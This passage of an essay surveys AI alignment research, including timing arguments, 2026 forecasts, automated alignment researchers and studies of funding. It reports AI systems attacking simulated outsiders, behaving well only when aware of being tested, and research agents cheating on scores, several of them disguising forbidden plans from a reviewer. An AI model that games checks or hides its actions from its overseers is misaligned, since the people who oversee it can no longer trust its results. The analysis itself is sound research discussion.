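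Even checks on current models can give conflicting results. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra tried to attack outsiders far more often than Sol in UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, although it usually said its surroundings were fabricated. Both findings could be correct if Astra's better behaviour doesn't extend to long hacking tasks. That would be an example of the problem Pachocki describes.

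Some researchers want to build the missing theory. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. The paper holds that alignment requires a scientific understanding of that whole chain. Hubinger likewise wants a science for predicting, before a training run, whether the model will generalise well. He suggests studying influence functions, which estimate how much particular training data contributed to a given behaviour.

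### A test with an older model

Researchers can test part of this dispute now, because they have several generations of models to work with. A contributor to an online discussion asked whether people who had experimented only with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, could have found methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack by a far more capable model. It would be very good news if methods developed on the old model worked on the new one. If years of work on GPT-4o couldn't produce any that did, the contributor would have almost no hope of getting superintelligence right on the first try.

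A version of the test could go like this:

1. Researchers develop alignment methods using only the older model, and then fix them in writing.
2. They apply the methods, unchanged, to a copy of a much stronger model that has had no other safety training. A second copy gets no safety training, and a third gets the best current methods.
3. They give all three copies long hacking tasks, some of them impossible, on a sealed network with simulated outsiders to attack.

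They could score the result much as Burns and colleagues scored weak-to-strong training. Suppose the copy with no safety training attacks outsiders in 60 percent of runs, the copy with the old methods in 30 percent, and the copy with current methods in 10 percent. The old methods then achieve (60 − 30) / (60 − 10) = 0.6 of the reduction that current methods achieve. Repeating this with older and newer starting models would show how quickly that share falls as the gap in capability widens.

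The test would have to overcome some of the same problems it is meant to study. Researchers today know how the Hugging Face attack happened, so they might design methods around it that nobody would have thought of in 2024. They would also need to measure other failures, preferably chosen by people outside the team. The stronger model might also recognise the sealed network as a test, and the attack rate could then be low because the model was behaving well for the test. Researchers could suppress its awareness of being tested, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the rate rises.

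Another participant in the discussion objected that only a negative answer would be conclusive. If the methods succeed, that shows they transfer between those two models, but the question was about all later models too, including the first one that people can't switch off. Developers are also most likely to move to such a model when it seems unlike anything before it, which is when past results are least useful.

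This is true, but it applies to every empirical prediction, and a negative answer would be valuable by itself. If methods from 2024 already fail on 2026 models, a developer who plans to use today's methods on a superintelligence would have to explain why they should carry over any better.

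## Doing the work now or leaving it to AI researchers

Today's methods may fail on much stronger systems, so researchers could wait until those systems are closer and it is clearer what has to be aligned. But if most researchers wait and the systems arrive sooner than expected, hardly anyone will have worked on the problem.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives reasons both to work now and to wait. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than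 a tenth of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more work. Skills and good organisation are useful for longer if people develop them early, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Of these considerations, Ord was least sure how much this one mattered.

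In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI had been 2040. With that much time available, Ord recommended spending the first decade mostly on direction and growth and leaving most direct research for later. He made an exception for early research that would show which risks were real or make the subject respectable among academics.

Nearsightedness is a particular problem for the AGI framing because researchers can't yet observe the future systems it concerns, whereas those who study cheating by today's coding agents can observe both the agents and the cheating.

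### A formula for early and late arrival

Ord later added a reason to do direct research early, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. AI might arrive sooner than expected, and only people working now can prepare for that. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared extra work on making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years with extra work on making it safe if that takes 20 to 70 years.

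Nobody knows how hard either problem is, so he assumed the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the total work. Suppose each doubling of the work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year then adds about 1.4 points if people will have done 10 by an early deadline, but only about 0.14 points if they will have done 100 by a late one. Even if the early deadline is only a fifth as likely as the late one, the extra year is worth about twice as much when aimed at the early one.

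In general, with S for the problem if AI comes soon and L for the problem if it comes later:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *v* is the value of a little extra work, *p* is the probability of having to face the problem, *n* is how relevant work done now is likely to be, and *r* is the total work people will have done by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much.

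This version assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. A second version assumes that each field grows exponentially from the work already done, so a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost at the deadline. The ratio then becomes *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S), where *h* is the work done so far. With the medians, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions.

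His colleagues' estimates varied widely. For the first version, multiplying their lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying their highest gives 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, and that people were perhaps doing too little to prepare for an early arrival. A later model by the Center on Long-Term Risk, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also favours spending more now.

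### What the forecasts of 2026 change

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon. The AI Futures Project now expects it very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all six forecasters predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They use the term to mean that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

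This was a sudden change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than his colleagues did, gave even odds at the time that it would arrive before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the models' combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even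 under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent.

The estimate is less certain than the forecast based on it might suggest. It covers one company, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. However, Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or the middle of 2028.

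In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His median estimate for when AI will transform the world is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

The table applies the first version of Cotton-Barratt's formula to these forecasts and keeps his other two medians, 1.5 and 10. "Later" covers everything that is not "soon".

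| Forecast | *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Value of work for early arrival, relative to late |
|---|---|---|
| Median in 2015, within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| 10 percent chance within 3 years | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 35 percent chance before 2028 | 0.54 | 8 |
| 65 percent chance before 2028 | 1.86 | 28 |

The second row uses Ord's interval, and the last two use the range from Lifland and colleagues. Even a 10 percent chance of early arrival favours preparing for it, as long as people would do ten times as much work if AI came later.

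Ord recommends hedging in this way, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and bet on AI arriving early. Founding a research field or training students takes years to produce results, but could be extremely valuable if AI arrives late. He nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and is glad he wrote it.

If the November forecast is right, most of Ord's 2014 advice no longer applies. Someone who starts a doctorate now would finish too late. Nearsightedness would also be less of a reason to wait, because systems that arrive within a year or so will probably resemble current ones.

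Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated how much work people would do. If thousands of copies of a model did alignment research in the last few months before the deadline, the total work *r* could be enormous even if that deadline came early. One more year of human effort on the same problems would then add very little. It would matter much more whether people could trust those copies and had given them the right questions.

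### Leike's plan

An automated alignment researcher is an AI that does alignment research at least as well as people do. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, started a team called Superalignment to build one at roughly human level. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he argued that such a researcher was in sight. His argument goes roughly like this:

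1. Aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, because it would be so much smarter than people.
2. People don't have to do it themselves. "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly," he writes. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.
3. They will be able to read and understand what this model does, because it works at their own level in their own field.
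4. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, the model could too.
5. Current models are getting close through many small improvements, so developers can adjust their safeguards along the way.

If this is right, making present models trustworthy is enough for now, even for a researcher who cares only about superintelligence.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defends the second step by arguing that building an AI that can do only alignment research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do that research too. He thinks it is probably much easier, although some people believe it is nearly as hard.

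The fourth step assumes the model has enough time. Carlsmith lists several ways to fail even with a good automated researcher, such as giving it too little computing power or starting too late. The step also doesn't help if the problem is too hard for human-level researchers.

Leike accepts that alignment research is a "hard fuzzy task", a kind on which his own team made little progress in 2025, but replies that much of it has measurable results. Researchers can score weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered, and product alignment by automated audits. If a model lacks the judgement to pick good ideas, it could try many, keep the interesting results and replicate them several times.

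He also describes how research at Anthropic changed during 2025. At the beginning of the year, people wrote most of the research code by hand. By the end, Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard experiments mostly alone and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools, which suggests that the tools were useful but still far from able to replace the team.

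### What automated researchers have achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, shared findings on a forum, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, at which Burns and colleagues had little success.

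Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, far more than the two people did, but the improvement is still very large. When the agents weren't each given a different starting idea, they soon settled on similar approaches and made much less progress.

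The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding, while the second best worked in maths but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspected they had not applied it well, but also noted that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on.

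The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran them to find out. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Another copy read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model. The researchers also threw out methods that made the small model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge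 or following instructions.

The best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the gains extended to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to a larger model.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods and gave each up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

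In the part closest to Leike's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap in automated audits. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, a very small difference compared with the one between people and superintelligence.

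Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. Another version of their report has the more exact title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents can improve a score that people already know how to measure, which fits Leike's argument, but neither experiment tested them on a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

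### Hubinger's reasons not to wait

Hubinger calls it a very good plan to get as far as possible and then use the best available model as an automated researcher. He still wants people to work on the hard problems themselves, for four reasons:

- Automation is gradual, so alignment research will probably still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive.
- Developers have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of those problems.
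- People who have never worked on the hard problems won't know what they are building the researcher for, and can't judge how well it is doing.
- A race between developers might leave too little time at the end.

Leike's third step partly addresses the second reason, since a developer who can follow a model's work has a good chance of noticing its faults. But this depends on the model reaching human level before it learns to hide those faults. Lifland and colleagues don't think AI companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want the whole industry to pause.

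The August experiment has some bearing on the third reason. Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human researcher's idea to start from, and these agents did no better than those that chose their own. This suggests people may not need to supply the methods. However, people had already chosen the faults and benchmarks, and Hubinger worries that they won't be able to do this for problems they haven't studied.

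Leike shares the fourth worry. He expects that automating AI research could speed up capabilities so much that little time would remain to work out how to align a superintelligence. Hubinger's answer is to aim automated research directly at the hard problems, not just at faults that are easy to see.

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith asks how people would know whether an automated researcher's work was any good. He sorts research into three kinds, from easiest to hardest to judge. The first improves a measurable score, as when a training method raises the performance gap recovered. The second is ordinary experimental science, where people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and experts often disagree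 for a very long time.

Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part because people have a good record of judging science. He is more worried about conceptual work, which includes describing new threats, developing theories of agency and making the overall case that a system is safe.

Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of supervising AI, study how training generalises and look inside models. People could use the results to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual questions. This order works only if building the first trustworthy automated researcher doesn't require major conceptual advances, and Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that it doesn't.

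All this becomes harder if the AI is deliberately deceiving people, because it might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers could still get some useful experimental work from such a system if they can check every result thoroughly, but he considers this dangerous and only a temporary measure.

Critics mock the idea of using AI for alignment research as getting the AI to do our alignment homework. Carlsmith replies that nobody makes this complaint about using AI for cancer research, and that people plan to hand over many kinds of difficult work to AI. The comparison is partly fair, but trials usually catch a failed cancer drug before it reaches the public, and there may be no equivalent test for flawed alignment research.

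### Mistakes shared by many copies

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Each generation of agents would help people estimate the chance that the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals. People would combine many studies into this estimate, and the studies could share a mistake.

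Suppose that each of ten studies has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they are all wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance is at least one in ten. Someone who doesn't know about the shared assumption could be far too confident, even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct.

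Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share assumptions more than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same weights and learned from the same data. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI researchers may also make mistakes that a person would not, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being examined that it is in a test.

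A reader of Leike's essay raised much the same objection. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. An AI's judgement also affects small choices throughout a project, such as what to plot and which result looks interesting, so people can't check it separately. Leike suggests that models replicate their best findings many times. Replication by copies of one model would catch chance results, but probably not a blind spot that every copy has.

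Both of Anthropic's experiments show that copies tend to converge on similar ideas. The April agents did so unless people gave them different starting points, and in August 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. The August agents still improved their scores, but they had benchmarks that showed when an idea failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions that have no such check.

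Chen and colleagues accept the distinction. They chose measurable faults partly because a benchmark would show whether a fix worked, without relying on a fallible person's judgment. For harder questions, Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the right answer is known. They also suggest having one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

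Carlsmith replies more generally that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, because they need to judge AI work in many other fields, including their own capabilities research. Bowkis and colleagues think AI work is easier to judge in capabilities research, since a developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again, whereas releasing a powerful model to find out whether it is aligned is unsafe. Chen and colleagues likewise expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the faults that matter appear only when an agent works for days. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on benchmark scores, so the estimate doesn't show that alignment research has sped up as much.

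## How each framing directs publications, attention and money

Somebody has to decide which AI safety problems get staff, computing power and grants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspected that AI safety research often proceeds as if only catastrophes from future systems mattered. Critics outside the field say that talk of such catastrophes diverts attention and money from people AI is harming now. Researchers can test parts of these claims with paper counts, survey experiments and grant records.

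### What peer-reviewed research was about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the academic literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This gave them 2,783 candidates, of which they kept 383.

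A review co-written by Kasirzadeh sorts 383 AI safety papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common is noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails because some of its training labels are wrong. The second most common is a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing what a neural network is doing. The rarest is "undesirable behavior", a category that includes proofs about agents that tamper with their own reward and the few papers directly about extinction. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a way to reduce a risk.

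By this count, AI safety was mostly ordinary engineering on present systems, but the search favoured that result. The word "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data whose authors may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The databases also leave out online forums and most preprints, where many people with the AGI framing publish. Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment and Cotra's proposal for sandwiching both came out as online essays. The search ended before most of the recent experiments on language models, such as the auditing game.

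The size of the field depends even more on the definition. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation. It puts this at 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly 150 times as many as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces the field's history through a catalogue of events. Foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. This is a change of method and doesn't show that people lost interest in AGI, since someone who tests weak-to-strong training to prepare for superintelligence would count as doing technical safety.

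### How separate safety and ethics are

Research on discrimination, surveillance and other present harms is often called AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often AI ethics researchers write papers with safety researchers. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers.

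In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. These numbers are consistent if about 47 of every 100 collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have been within a field, so the two fields are more separate than chance would explain.

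The divide between the two fields may be smaller than it looks. The calculation has only two groups, yet Roytburg and Miller classified 51 percent of these authors as mixed. They seem to have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each one to a side. An author needed only one keyword from the other field to count as mixed, so the label doesn't prove much, but it is hard to call a community deeply insular when half of its regular authors are mixed even by this loose measure.

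Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of collaboration between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, since co-authorship networks tend to depend on a few busy people whatever the subject. A better sign of separation is that five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random.

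People can read and use each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, therefore looked at the papers' content. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, this time including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high:

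| Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Name for this | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalized coexistence | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"Disengagement" is a loaded word for the first row. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores show only that a paper doesn't discuss the other field. A researcher who makes image classifiers work better on blurred photographs has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring.

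The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Only the ethics papers used terms such as racial disparity and facial recognition, and they were almost alone in studying how people can appeal against an automated decision. Reward tampering, self-improving agents and collusion between agents appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Both fields worked on opaque models, misleading benchmarks, malicious use, and ways of learning what people value. The two fields' safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. They want researchers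 to study such conflicts systematically, which hardly anyone does now. Robustness was a topic in 20 percent of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 that bridged the fields.

None of these studies sorted papers by framing. Many of the safety papers study present systems, and a database can't show how much of that work was done with AGI in mind. A count weights every paper equally, so a funder can't use it to identify the ones that reduced harm. It also can't show what people would have written if nobody had talked about AGI, which is what the critics' claim is about.

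### The case that AGI is a distraction

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The organisation AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems on people's rights, has since made a fuller case. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that they take long-term risks seriously and object to letting AGI dominate the debate. Their argument has four parts:

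1. People who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking which AI systems society wants, and ask only how to align the one that is coming.
2. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people. No present harm can compete with the result.
3. Money follows. The examples include $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research and OpenAI's grants for aligning superhuman systems.
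4. This suits AI companies, which can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding accountability for what their products do now.

Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and future harms could help each other in theory, but they think this won't happen as long as one side's calculations always put extinction first. They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with a short causal chain. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate against a real existential threat, but this longer path is harder to quantify.

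The second part is less decisive than it seems, because the calculation doesn't need future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to dispute either the probability or the method of multiplying it by the number of deaths. Loi and colleagues dispute both, and they point out that the probabilities come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened.

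The best-known such opinion comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. This estimate is a poor guide to those researchers' priorities, since someone could believe it and still work on biased software because that problem is easier to make progress on.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, criticise AGI as a goal for all AI research, not only for safety. Their idea of "generality debt" is closest to the distraction claim. It resembles technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they take a shortcut. A laboratory that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what the system is for, how to test it and which social questions it raises. Safety researchers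 could build up a similar debt by leaving a specific harm alone on the assumption that a well-aligned general system would take care of it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people share the word AGI without agreeing on what it means. They object, for instance, that OpenAI's definition, which is based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work, reduces social and scientific questions to economic ones. They prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

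These are reasons to expect distraction. Neither paper measures whether it happens.

### Testing the claim on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated various risks.

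If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
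| Impact of immediate harms, if they happen (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks. Only one of the six results for immediate harms, a drop of 0.42 in May, suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in June with a larger sample. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

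This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects. An experiment in which people divided a fixed budget between the two would test the critics' worry more directly. We also can't infer the effect of years of coverage from five headlines. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says only that debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

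Talk of extinction may not direct the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Legislation is further removed from public opinion, since a few well-placed advisers can influence a bill whatever the public thinks. Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows that people with the AGI framing had access to a lawmaker. To show that this access distracted from present harms, someone would have to find a measure against those harms that failed, or was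 never written, because of it.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety. In September 2026 it said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, according to Manifund, a charitable funding platform. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's giving to all causes that year at around $1 billion, so AI received about a third. The grants are getting larger. The public database for Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, an average of $1.7 million. The 75 listed so far for 2026 average $3.2 million, excluding the $160 million for Resolution.

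Figures for other funders come from *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025), from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from the UK's AISI and from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | over $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | about $29 million for AI, out of $34.33 million |
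| Alignment Project (UK AISI and partners) | from July 2025 | £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants |
| AI Safety Fund (AI developers and charities) | from late 2023 | over $10 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2026 | $100 million planned |

The figures cover different periods, and those for Longview and Macroscopic may include money for other causes, so their sum would not be a reliable total. The column also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

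By one 2025 estimate, about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety and 500 on other safety work, such as policy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the field had nearly tripled in three years. But a reader pointed out that OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees to 3,000 since 2021.

These records show that a lot of charitable money goes to people worried about advanced AI, but not that it came at the expense of work on present harms. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, in which case work on biased software would have lost nothing. Loi and colleagues argue that AGI gets an outsized share, but they give no comparable total for work on accountability, so nobody can calculate the share. The grants are also hard to divide between the framings. The AI Safety Fund, for example, has paid for tests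 of whether present agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

### Who should pay for product safety

Some people within the AGI framing have the opposite complaint, that money meant for superintelligence safety ends up improving today's products. In one critic's account, researchers believe that extinction is the most important risk from AI, and so that alignment is the most important research. They conclude that they should practise by aligning the systems they have. Each step sounds reasonable, but they end up running evaluations and monitoring chatbots, which any company that sells a chatbot has to do anyway.

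The critic relies on neglectedness, an idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. An extra dollar usually achieves more on a problem that few others are paying for. Suppose a charity gives $10 million for safety tests on which the company would otherwise have spent $8 million. If the company keeps its money, the charity has bought only $2 million of extra testing. The critic would let companies pay for product safety, as some already pay Apollo Research for evaluations, and keep charitable money for risks that no customer will pay to reduce.

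Another worry is that making present systems safer could speed up the development of more advanced ones. If charities paid to make today's self-driving cars safer because they feared rogue ones later, people would buy more cars, and the income would help to build the next generation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes the same connection but presents it as a benefit. It describes doubts about the reliability and security of agents as a leading obstacle to adoption, and research on these problems as a way to enable innovation as well as protect people.

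The argument is convincing for faults that customers notice. A company has much less reason to pay for a test that might delay its next release, or for research on a fault that won't show until models are far more capable. Even for present harms, customer demand isn't always enough. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On child sexual abuse images, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. If they are right, holding companies to account for present systems, as AlgorithmWatch does, may be more neglected than further research on those systems.

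Methods also move between the two purposes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers in 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, and 1,777 in 2025. Both sides can use this example. People worried about AGI developed a method that turned out to be useful in products, which suggests that one budget can serve both purposes. But the method no longer needs charitable funding as a result, and it helped to create the market that is paying for more capable models.

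### Christiano's worry and Casper's reply

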